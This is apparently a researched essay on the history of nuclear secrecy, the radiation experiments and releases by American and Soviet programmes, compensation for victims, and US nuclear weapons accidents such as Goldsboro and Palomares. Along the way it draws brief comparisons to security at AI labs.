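Nuclear secrecy was supposed to keep the bomb from enemies, and its clearest success came before the American government had much of a nuclear programme. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Europe, pressed his colleagues to stop publishing on fission. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that graphite could slow neutrons, as most reactors must to sustain a chain reaction. Galison credits this secrecy with leaving German scientists to struggle through the war with heavy water, which was much scarcer than graphite. Some historians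 give it less credit, because they think the Germans knew that purer graphite would work but judged it too expensive.

"Lock Down the Labs", the security chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, opens with Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret and argues that AI companies need similar secrecy. But Szilard and Fermi were private scientists censoring themselves, so the episode is better evidence for secrecy than for state custody.

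The Army's much stricter secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The quickest leak in his chronology is probably the MAUD report, a British study completed in July 1941 that found a bomb feasible. By September, John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, had sent Moscow a summary. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, but the Soviets didn't learn until March 1943, probably from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, that reactors could make it and that it would work in a bomb.

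Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and passed on a very detailed description of the implosion bomb the next year. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also spied there. InsideHook's *New Report Unmasks Fourth Spy at Manhattan Project* describes the much later discovery of a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer. A postwar Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages in total.

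Ord repeats the usual estimate that all this saved the Soviet programme one to two years, but warns that nobody can know for sure. Most of the two-year figure comes from the Soviets learning about plutonium in 1943 instead of in August 1945, when the Americans published it. Soviet scientists still had to do their own work. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that they used Fuchs's data to guide their research and check their results. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Roundtable Review 15-11* that the Soviets also had to work with different solders, glues and washers, and measure their properties themselves.

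Some of the leaks came from the secrecy itself. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that famous names had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. In 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the U.S. government published the Smyth Report, an official history meant to mark out what scientists could discuss. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (2025) calls it an intelligence operation designed to make bomb-building harder for other countries. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and noticed it was missing.

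Ord argues from the speed of these leaks that an AI company cannot count on building powerful AI first and then using its lead to make it safe. By his reasoning, even a company as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two years. He concedes that the Soviets had unusual advantages, especially many communist sympathisers, but guesses that spying will keep working.

### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

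Defenders of nuclear secrecy can argue that it helped by slowing states down, even if it stopped none of them. Wellerstein, who is mostly sceptical, gives the most reasonable version of this argument: if a state has to spend more money or a few more years because it lacks a piece of information, diplomats have more time to talk it out of building a bomb. He says this isn't crazy, though evidence for it is hard to find.

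There is some evidence that secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, better security would have delayed their bomb by about that long. France tested a fission bomb in 1960 but no hydrogen bomb until 1968, and French weapon scientists later wrote that a hint from a British official had helped them at the end. The strongest example is probably Pakistan. In the 1970s the engineer A.Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, an enrichment company backed by the British, Dutch and West German governments. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, whose willingness to pay shows that the designs were valuable.

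The evidence that secrecy offered only limited protection is at least as good. China went from its first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in under three years, with no known help on the design. Several countries developed centrifuges from published information and fairly basic engineering. Material often mattered as much as knowledge. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Wellerstein finds that states have usually succeeded or failed at getting nuclear weapons because of politics, cost, allies, treaties and sabotage, and seldom because of the information available to them. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, he doubts that secrecy does much more than slow states down a little.

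A delay of a year or two can still be valuable, and the record supports protecting detailed manufacturing designs much more than protecting scientific ideas. As early as 1970, a Pentagon panel led by the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that there was far too much secrecy, and that even releasing information unilaterally would be better than the existing system.

Wellerstein also says that secrecy matters more for technology such as computer viruses, because the code is the finished product, whereas a bomb design is useless without factories. A stolen AI model is more like the virus, although the thief still needs computers to run it.

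### What governments hid from their own people

Secrecy also kept information from Congress. During the war Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, advised him that defending the bomb project's budget before Congress would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds. Stalin knew more about the project than most senators did. According to Wellerstein, secrecy also hid the project's shift from deterring a German bomb to planning to use one on Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb.

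After the war, officials used secrecy to avoid lawsuits. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and by early 1947 some of the researchers wanted to publish a paper on the results. AEC officials could find no reliable record of consent. The presidential committee whose report appears in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* found that the officials reclassified the paper that March because they feared a "devastating lawsuit" and its publicity.

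On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this a general instruction. In a memorandum transcribed by the blogger Valtin (2012), he told the agency's Oak Ridge office to release no document about human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The memorandum does not mention the Soviet Union or any other enemy. The AEC was then less than four months old, and the civilian control its supporters had fought for did not prevent this kind of secrecy.

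Britain's best-known case came ten years later, in October 1957. A reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, and spread radioactive material over the surrounding farmland. Sir William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, ran an inquiry and finished his report in about two weeks. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish it and released a shorter official account that left out most of the detail. That account blamed poor instruments and errors of judgement by the staff, and admitted some organisational weaknesses.

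Macmillan was then trying to persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, which it had largely stopped in 1946. He worried that the full report would make Congress doubt British competence. The two countries signed an agreement in July 1958, but the British public could not read Penney's full report until 1988. Unlike the AEC's lawyers, Macmillan was protecting a serious national interest, but he did so by keeping an ally's legislators and his own voters from judging how well his government ran its reactors. The Soviet government went further and denied the 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant for more than thirty years.

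These cases are not typical of what is in the files. Wellerstein once received two copies of a classified guide that two officials had censored differently, so he could combine them to read some of the hidden passages. Most were dull technical details, such as the size of a nozzle. He found officials who argued with one another and were often reasonable, not a conspiracy. But the same rules cover nozzle sizes and the plutonium injections, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of information an official is withholding. Sudha Setty, a law professor who took part in the roundtable on Wellerstein's book, notes that officials have used secrecy to cover up inefficiency and malfunctions, particularly where nuclear work did great harm to people and the environment.

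Wellerstein thinks the greater harm from secrecy was to public debate. Many Americans came to feel that nuclear weapons were not a subject for ordinary people, even when the facts were available, and left decisions about them to a very small group. He believes this helped the stockpile grow as large as it did.

### The files opened in the 1990s

On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, began releasing nuclear secrets on a scale no official had attempted since the Smyth Report. Over the next few years she published a complete list of American nuclear tests, the government's stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of the classified research on laser fusion. About a fifth of the tests had never been officially announced, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. In January 1994 Clinton set up the committee that investigated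 the radiation experiments, and Haywood's memorandum became public.

Damage from O'Leary's first announcement is hard to find, although a Washington Times columnist called the announcement the most devastating attack on American national security since Pearl Harbor. North Korea is the only country to have become a nuclear state since the announcement, and it used plutonium from its own reactor and centrifuge technology from Pakistan.

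Galison doubts that O'Leary would have released as much as she did without pressure from industry, which wanted to use the technology. She still released only a small part of the classified material. In 1995 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, estimated that the Department of Energy held 280 million pages of classified documents, which would take its reviewers 9,000 years to review.

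The openness did not last. Later in the decade Congress ordered officials to check records that other agencies had already cleared for release, in case they contained Restricted Data (National Archives, *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*). O'Leary's successors returned to the older habits of secrecy, though they could not take back what she had published. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that an agency head who believes in openness matters more than a well-written classification policy. The law that made nuclear information secret from the moment it was created stayed in force throughout.

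## What harm did nuclear programmes do to their own people?

In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which had fourteen members, all private citizens and most of them experts in medicine, ethics, history or law. It was to investigate experiments from 1944 to 1974, the year the government first issued comprehensive rules on human research, and cases in which officials had released radioactive material on purpose. The Committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) describes sixteen public meetings, more than 200 witnesses and hundreds of thousands of documents. Agencies declassified some of the most important documents at the Committee's request, but had evidently lost or destroyed others years before.

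### Four thousand experiments

The Committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored with money, equipment or radioactive material, but counting them all as abuses greatly overstates the case. Most were tracer studies, in which a doctor gives someone a small amount of a radioactive substance and follows it through the body with a detector. The Committee's full *ACHRE Report* concluded that the doses were probably similar to those in research today and unlikely to have harmed the adults who received them. Only fragments survive about most of the experiments, so this conclusion is an informed guess, and the Committee could not rule out that some people were harmed. The AEC openly promoted this work, which helped produce new treatments, including radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer.

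In some of the worse tracer studies, researchers gave iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, to children who could gain nothing from it. About 500 people in these studies faced an added cancer risk of at least one in a thousand. The Committee expected 1.3 extra thyroid cancers among them and probably no early deaths, because doctors can cure more than nine in ten cases. At Vanderbilt University's hospital in the 1940s, staff fed radioactive iron to about 800 pregnant women. The women had not consented, according to *Vanderbilt University Radiation Exposure Class Action Lawsuit*, an account by their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. Their lawsuit settled for $10.3 million in 1998. The women's children may have had more cancers than usual, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the iron caused them.

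The agencies were much better at limiting doses than at asking permission. From 1947 the AEC required hospitals that wanted its radioactive material to set up committees to review the risks. In the same year its general manager wrote that researchers must get "informed consent in writing" before giving patients anything harmful. The Committee found little evidence that anyone passed this rule on, and the AEC's own guidance for researchers did not mention it. Doctors then commonly used patients as research subjects without telling them. The Committee blamed officials and researchers for lacking proper safeguards when an experiment could not help the patient, and blamed them less when it might have. These judgements are not simply hindsight, since the Committee measured agencies partly against their own rules at the time.

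### Eighteen people injected with plutonium

The Manhattan Project's doctors needed to know how the body handles plutonium so that they could set safe limits for the workers who made it. From 1945 to 1947 they injected 18 hospital patients in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and California with plutonium. They injected another 11 patients with polonium or uranium, and none of the 29 could expect any medical benefit.

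How much the patients knew varied from site to site. At Oak Ridge, a doctor said he had injected a Mr. Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, without obtaining consent. The Chicago patients were told that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit, which was misleading because there was no chance it would benefit them. At Rochester, all the evidence suggests that the plutonium patients knew nothing. The polonium group was probably the exception, since they seem to have volunteered after someone explained the general problem to them.

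The doctors tried to limit the danger by choosing patients who were likely to die before a cancer could develop, and the Chicago team gave the highest doses only to the terminally ill. But some patients elsewhere had been misdiagnosed, and a few lived for more than twenty years. The Advisory Committee could not establish whether plutonium had physically harmed any individual. It accepted that the results still help to protect nuclear workers, but judged the experiments unethical because the doctors had deceived people and used them as a mere means, when they could have asked for volunteers. People had written to the AEC offering to take part in such research.

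The government went on deceiving patients and their families long after the war. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) memorandum on human experiments suggests that the plutonium injections were kept secret for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. In 1973 the AEC examined surviving patients again without telling them why, and told relatives of dead patients that the follow-up concerned past medical treatment. This later deception is stronger evidence against the government as a steward than the injections themselves, because wartime urgency cannot explain it.

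### Whole-body radiation in Cincinnati

Between 1960 and 1971 Eugene Saenger, a radiologist at the University of Cincinnati, exposed about 90 people with advanced cancer to whole- or partial-body radiation. Most of them were black. The Defense Department wanted to know how radiation would affect soldiers in a nuclear war, and it paid $651,000, about 60 per cent of the funding. O'Connor (2010), in *Historian revisits a battlefield of Cold War medicine*, reports that patients' families complained that the patients may have agreed to radiation but did not know how deadly it could be or that the military was involved.

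The doses were far above those of the tracer studies. Doctors measure absorbed radiation in grays. One gray delivered to the whole body in a short time can make a healthy person sick, and about four will kill half of those who go untreated. Some of the Cincinnati patients received about two. In 1973 Saenger and his colleagues identified eight patients whose deaths the radiation might have hastened, if it alone had caused the damage to their blood and bone marrow. The Committee could not settle the question because it had no means to review each patient's medical history.

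Saenger said he was trying to shrink tumours that surgeons could not remove. Many specialists already doubted that whole-body radiation did much for the kinds of cancer most of his patients had, but the idea was not absurd, and such radiation later became part of the treatment for leukaemia. The historian Gerald Kutcher, whose book O'Connor describes, found that the Committee was badly split over Saenger and could not distinguish his practices from those of his peers. Some of his colleagues had raised concerns as early as 1966. The university stopped the work only after the press began to write about it, and turned down the Defense Department's offer to renew the contract.

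The families sued, and in 1999 a judge approved a settlement of $5.4 million, according to Deseret News' *Radiation victims get $5.4 million*, or $3.6 million, according to O'Connor. Each family was to get about $50,000 and a name on a plaque at the hospital. The defendants never conceded that the radiation had contributed to any death. TLPJ, a lawyers' group that counted 88 victims, had objected that the deal would settle the claims of people irradiated without their consent and give their families no way to opt out.

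### The Green Run

Hanford's operators extracted plutonium by dissolving irradiated uranium in acid, which freed radioactive iodine. They normally let the uranium cool for 90 to 100 days first, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. They also used scrubbers to catch about 90 per cent of the iodine in the gas. On 3 December 1949 they processed uranium that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting a plutonium plant from the gases it gave off.

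According to the Advisory Committee, about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) A later reanalysis, *Green Run*, puts the release at about 11,000 curies, plus or minus 3,000. The weather was unsuitable for the test, and the cloud stayed over the area for days. Radioactivity on some vegetation reached 400 times the level that scientists then considered safe for livestock in the long term. Hanford's manager thought the risk to people was negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. He did not know that children would get most of their dose from the milk of cows that had eaten the contaminated grass.

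Scientists estimate the harm from a release like this by working out how much material escaped, tracing where it went with weather records and measurements, calculating the doses people received, and multiplying those by a cancer risk drawn from studies of other exposed groups. For the Green Run, the Committee calculated 0.04 expected cancers among 30,000 people, so the release probably gave nobody cancer. Routine production was a much bigger hazard. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947, from which the Committee expected about 1.6 thyroid cancers among the 3,200 people it counted. A federally funded study of people who had lived near Hanford as children later found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease.

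It is hard to say what the country gained from the risk of the Green Run. The Air Force's secret histories of atomic intelligence do not mention it, and a 1952 AEC manual on the subject mentions it only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument.

Residents learned of the Green Run in 1986, when activists' requests led the Department of Energy to release 19,000 pages of documents on Hanford's early years. Hanford had also kept its monitoring of local farms secret. In 1946 one of its biologists, Karl Herde, toured them posing as a livestock expert from the Department of Agriculture, and held a radiation detector to the animals' throats when the owners weren't looking. The Committee found several hundred other deliberate releases, most of them tests of weapons or equipment. It thought direct harm to the public was unlikely where doses had been estimated, and concluded that the greatest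 damage was to trust. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes its view that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed. That may be true of the experiments and the deliberate releases, but it is not true of the mines or the largest bomb tests.

### Miners and fallout

The worst harm the Committee documented in the United States was to uranium miners. Radon, a radioactive gas, seeps out of uranium ore, and its decay products lodge in the lungs. At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer as a result. Government doctors studied the miners while they worked and knew their exposure was well above dangerous levels, but the government neither made the mines ventilate properly nor adequately warned the men. Lung cancer deaths among white miners in the study eventually reached nearly six times the normal number.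 Many other miners were Navajo, and according to Native News Online, nearly 30 million tons of uranium were taken from Navajo land between 1944 and 1986.

Private companies ran most of the mines, and the AEC, their only customer, maintained that its legal authority over uranium began when the ore left the ground. The miners are therefore a mixed case, because a state monopoly set the demand and private employers exposed the workers. Ventilation fans would have saved many of the miners without revealing any military secrets.

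Fallout reached many more people. The United States carried out nearly 200 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1962, by the Department of Justice's count, about half of them in Nevada. The AEC assured people living downwind that they were in no danger. In the early 1950s it began warning film manufacturers before fallout arrived, because it could ruin their products, but it did not warn families who drank local milk. In the late 1990s, government scientists estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers across the country, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because nobody measured most of the doses at the time and scientists disagree about how dangerous small doses are.

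The highest radiation doses from any American test were in the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, which the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations. On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo exploded there with a yield of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, and the wind carried the fallout over inhabited islands. The people of Rongelap received between 1.6 and 1.9 grays before the Navy evacuated them two days later. Many had burns and lost hair, and most of the young children later developed thyroid tumours. In 2004 the National Cancer Institute estimated that all the tests there would cause about 530 extra cancers among the islanders, and in 2010 it lowered the estimate to about 170 after reconstructing the doses again.

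American doctors treated the islanders and also studied them for decades, which led many to believe the exposure had been an experiment. The Committee found no evidence that the exposure was deliberate. But in 1957 the AEC let the Rongelap people go home to an island that was still contaminated, and they left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it was safe.

Estimates of fatal cancers from all the world's atmospheric tests vary even more. The Committee's table lists 12,000 expected deaths, while a physicians' group opposed to nuclear weapons estimated in 1991 that there would be 430,000 by the year 2000. Both figures come from multiplying tiny doses by billions of people, so they depend heavily on whether risk stays proportional to dose at such low levels and on how many years of exposure they include.

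### The Soviet programme

Soviet plutonium came from Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that opened in 1948. In the worst early years, workers who separated plutonium there received about 1 gray a year on average, while the average worker at Hanford in the United States received a few hundredths of a gray over an entire career. Mayak's doctors diagnosed well over a thousand cases of chronic radiation sickness, which hardly appears in the American literature. Outsiders could study the medical records only after the Soviet Union collapsed, through joint projects such as the one that produced *Acute Radiation Syndrome in Russian Nuclear Workers* (Wald, Day and colleagues, 2001).

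Between 1949 and 1956 Mayak also poured about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. Much of this waste was long-lived, unlike Hanford's iodine, and it included strontium-90, which settles in bone and takes 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away, mostly years after the worst contamination, without telling them the real reason. Other villages stayed, and Russia was still resettling people from one of them, Muslyumovo, in the late 2000s. Researchers who followed about 30,000 villagers attribute to the radiation roughly 2 per cent of their deaths from solid cancers and about half of their leukaemias, excluding one type that radiation is not thought to cause. These figures have shifted as scientists have revised the doses. In 1957 a waste tank at the plant exploded and spread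 about 2 million curies across the region, and the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people.

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests from 1949 to 1989 at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, 116 of them above ground. Estimates of the radiation dose in Dolon, a village under the cloud from the first test, range from about half a gray to more than two. In 1957 the government opened a clinic in the region to study the effects of radiation on local people, but called it a centre for brucellosis, a disease of livestock. The cover was similar to the one used at Hanford, where someone posed as a cattle inspector. Kazakhstan has since recognised more than a million people as victims of the tests, but that number is based on where people lived and does not show how many became ill.

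In September 1954 the Soviet army dropped a 40-kiloton bomb near Totskoye, in the southern Urals, and sent troops through the area within hours to practise fighting a nuclear war. About 45,000 soldiers took part and had to promise secrecy. Estimates of how many later fell ill are little more than guesses, because there is no reliable public record of their radiation doses or health. American commanders held similar exercises in Nevada, and more than 200,000 American service personnel took part in atmospheric tests. Most were there to train or to run the tests, but researchers used a small number as experimental subjects.

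### Compensation

People downwind of the Nevada tests first sought compensation in court. A federal judge in Utah ruled for ten of them in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law does not let citizens sue the government over policy decisions of this kind. Congress then passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. Claimants have to show that they lived or worked in a listed place for long enough and then developed a listed disease, but not that radiation caused it. This spares them an impossible task, but it makes the number of awards a poor measure of the number of people harmed. The compensation programme had paid out more than $2.5 billion when it lapsed in June 2024.

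Congress revived and widened it in July 2025, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program*, a clinic's guide for claimants, gives the old payments as up to $50,000 for people downwind and $75,000 for those who took part in tests. Both groups now receive $100,000, as do uranium workers. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* sets out who else now qualifies:

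- people who lived downwind anywhere in New Mexico, Utah or Idaho
- uranium workers employed up to the end of 1990, where the old law stopped at 1971
- people who fell ill after living near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, who get at least $50,000, or $25,000 for their survivors

Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, treats the change as an acknowledgement of the damage done by the first nuclear test, which took place in New Mexico almost exactly eighty years earlier. Legis1 counts more than 23,000 claims from people exposed to waste alone.

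Claims close on 31 December 2027. Stone (2025) criticises this deadline because it leaves victims and their families unsure whether Congress will renew the law. A 2026 bill would widen the law again, and its sponsor's summary, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Moylan, 2026), argues that the law still excludes exposed communities. The Marshall Islanders have a separate settlement. The United States put $150 million into a fund for them in 1986, and a tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

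### How much of this was the state's fault?

All this supports the critics' argument that a state with custody of nuclear technology and legal power to keep secrets harmed its own citizens and hid the harm. Defenders have three replies, each partly right.

One explanation for these harms is that medical ethics was poor everywhere. In 1966 an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described 22 unethical studies, including one in which doctors infected mentally disabled residents of a New York institution with hepatitis. Samuel Hellman, a cancer specialist whom O'Connor quotes, says that most of these studies came from prestigious professors and caused little outcry. Poor ethics throughout medicine is a good explanation of why doctors did not ask for consent, and it considerably weakens the plutonium and Cincinnati cases as evidence about governments in particular. It doesn't explain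 the miners, the Green Run or the false reassurances about fallout, because ordinary medicine had no equivalent of those.

Defenders also point out that universities and private hospitals did much of the work. The plutonium patients were in hospitals affiliated with three universities and at Oak Ridge. In the 1950s, Massachusetts General Hospital injected uranium into dying patients, one of whom was unconscious and unidentified. So private institutions were hardly a reliable check on the government. But their involvement does not clear the government, which supplied the material and much of the money, and at Cincinnati the university ended a project that the Pentagon was ready to continue.

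The third reply is that a government committee exposed the record. That deserves credit, because few institutions have opened their files to outsiders and published such a harsh judgement. But a 1986 congressional staff report on experiments involving about 695 people had changed little. Clinton acted only after a New Mexico newspaper named some of the plutonium patients in November 1993, when nearly all the victims were already dead.

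Comparison with the Soviet Union suggests that democracy improved safety more than honesty. The AEC took over Hanford in 1947, decided that wartime risks were no longer acceptable, and by 1949 had cut daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their peak, apart from the Green Run. In the same years, Mayak was pouring waste into the Techa. But Americans waited 36 years to hear about the Green Run, slightly longer than Soviet citizens waited for their government to admit the explosion at Mayak. The comparison is not a clean test of democracy, because the Soviet Union was also poorer, had just lost some 27 million people in the war, and was rushing to catch up under a dictator whose officials had good reason to fear him. Democracies also held many of their nuclear tests far from their own voters: the United States in the Marshall Islands, Britain in Australia, and France in Algeria and Polynesia.

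Elections and a free press seem to have protected people mainly when the public knew what the government was planning. In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller proposed using nuclear explosives to dig a harbour on the coast of northern Alaska, about thirty miles from the Inupiat village of Point Hope. The plan was public, and popular opposition stopped it in 1962. Around the same time, government scientists spread tiny amounts of radioactive material on the ground near the site to see how water would carry it, then buried the soil in mounds. The risk was minimal, but the villagers did not learn of the experiment until a researcher found correspondence about it in 1992.

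## How close did weapons accidents come to a nuclear explosion?

Unlike the radiation experiments and bomb tests, which officials planned and could have cancelled, accidents show whether a custodian can keep thousands of bombs from exploding when planes crash, fuel burns and people make mistakes. No nuclear weapon is known to have produced a nuclear explosion by accident, but people who have read the same files disagree about how close some came.

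### The official list of 32

The American military calls a serious nuclear weapons accident a "Broken Arrow". Its public record is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, which lists 32 accidents. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013), officials compiled the list because of a missile explosion in Arkansas in September 1980. The term is broad, covering any unexpected event in which a weapon or one of its nuclear parts burns, explodes, leaks radioactivity, disappears or endangers the public. In February 1958, for example, a bomber crew dropped a hydrogen bomb into the water near Savannah, Georgia, after a collision, and searchers never found it. In December 1964, a small rocket fired by mistake in a South Dakota silo, and a warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor.

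In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of these accidents, said that 16 of the 32 accidents in the official count could not have caused a nuclear explosion. In many early accidents, the nuclear core was in a separate capsule that crews inserted only when they needed it, so a crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion.

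He was more troubled by what the list leaves out. In January 1961 the pilot of an F-100 fighter at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, started the engine and accidentally dropped the plane's fuel tanks. They burst and caught fire, and flames surrounded the hydrogen bomb under the plane until firefighters put them out. The American and British governments denied that this had happened, and it is not among the 32. The list does include a very similar fire on a Pacific base in 1959, when the bomb's nuclear capsule was not near the plane.

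The official count has also changed. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, note that the department listed 17 accidents in 1968 and 27 by 1977. They cannot explain why its list still omits four failed Thor missile launches in 1962 at Johnston Island, in the Pacific. Schlosser also obtained a much longer secret list, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, which has about 1,000 entries for 1957 to 1967. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons had been in some kind of incident between 1950 and 1968.

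Schlosser thinks there have been hundreds of serious incidents, if not thousands. That depends heavily on what counts as serious, and he concedes that many of the thousand entries on the longer list are trivial. It is more worrying that Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, had never seen that list until he showed it to them. Sandia is the New Mexico laboratory that designs the electrical and safety systems of American warheads. As early as 1959, a Sandia physicist, Carl Carlson, had struggled to get accident reports from the armed services and had asked the Defense Department to send them all to the Atomic Energy Commission.

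### Goldsboro, January 1961

In the late 1950s the United States began to replace bombs whose nuclear core came in a separate capsule with "sealed-pit" weapons, which kept the core permanently inside. The new weapons were ready to use at once, but a crash could now scatter plutonium or, in principle, cause a nuclear explosion. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, then began keeping some bombers in the air around the clock with these weapons on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground.

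On 24 January 1961 the right wing of one of these bombers, a B-52, failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Two hydrogen bombs fell out as the plane broke up. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Designers had built these bombs to arm themselves in stages after the crew set a switch in the cockpit. Leaving the plane started a bomb's power supply, the fall triggered further steps, and hitting the ground sent the signal to fire. Only a deliberate drop was supposed to start this sequence, but a bomber breaking up in mid-air could release a bomb in much the same way.

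The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) uses Sandia's investigation to trace what happened to each bomb. The plane's twisting frame pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, which a crew member would normally have removed. The bomb's parachute opened, it went through the remaining arming stages, and on landing it sent the signal to fire. It did not explode because the cockpit switch was still set to "safe".

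The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb hit a field at high speed and broke apart before its main battery had started. Investigators found its safety switch pointing to "armed". The impact had turned the switch, but it had also wrecked the contacts the bomb needed to fire. Official accounts disagree about whether the conventional explosives went off. The Department of Defense's list records no explosion, while a 1987 Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) records one. A part containing uranium is still in the ground, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

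In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department (KVPR, 2013), reviewed a popular account of the crash. He found mistakes in it, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the country had come close to disaster. Global News reports that he counted four safeguards on the bomb. One did not work in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more. Only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" remained, and Jones thought an electrical short could have bypassed it. According to a film Sandia made for its own staff, switches of this kind had moved by accident in some 30 other incidents.

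Michael Maggelet, who co-wrote a history of these accidents, thinks the alarm over them is hysteria. In *Goldsboro*, Maggelet (2013) argues that two crew members in separate parts of the plane had to complete at least 19 steps before the bombs could arm, that the bombs' own batteries could not turn the safety switch, and that two other safety switches also held. He answers "Not at all" when asked how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion.

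This is hard to reconcile with Sandia's own findings. Its investigators wrote two reports within weeks of the crash, and both concluded that the first bomb had gone through its normal arming sequence and that the switch set to "safe" had prevented a nuclear explosion. The 1987 review reached the same conclusion. But Maggelet's objection does expose a weakness in the popular claim that the bomb was one switch away from exploding, which counts the remaining safeguards without measuring how likely the last one was to fail. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of that likelihood. Goldsboro still looks like a near miss, because one event defeated several safeguards at once and the remaining switch was of a type with a record of faults.

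In 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told colleagues that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion in crashes in Goldsboro, North Carolina, and in Texas. Wellerstein estimates that fallout from the Goldsboro bomb could have reached lethal levels over nearly a thousand square miles.

### From Palomares to Minot

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling plane above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and seven of the eleven men on the two planes died. The conventional explosives went off in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs, according to the Department of Defense, or three, according to the National Security Archive. The explosions scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. Another bomb fell into the sea. While it was missing, Air Force spokesmen had to call it "the thing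 that is not a bomb". The Navy recovered it in April.

Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. One crew member died, and all four hydrogen bombs broke up and burned. The Strategic Air Command ended its airborne alert that year. The Department of Defense gives the accidents as one reason, along with the cost and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack, so the alert had become easier to give up by the time it ended.

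In September 1980, a repairman near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket that fell down the silo and punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. Eight and a half hours later the fuel exploded, killing one man, injuring 21 and throwing the warhead out of the silo. Recovery teams found the warhead intact. A few days before the Arkansas accident, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons had caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The fire is not on the official list of 32 accidents, although an expert later told senators in a closed hearing that a different wind could have made it worse than Chernobyl.

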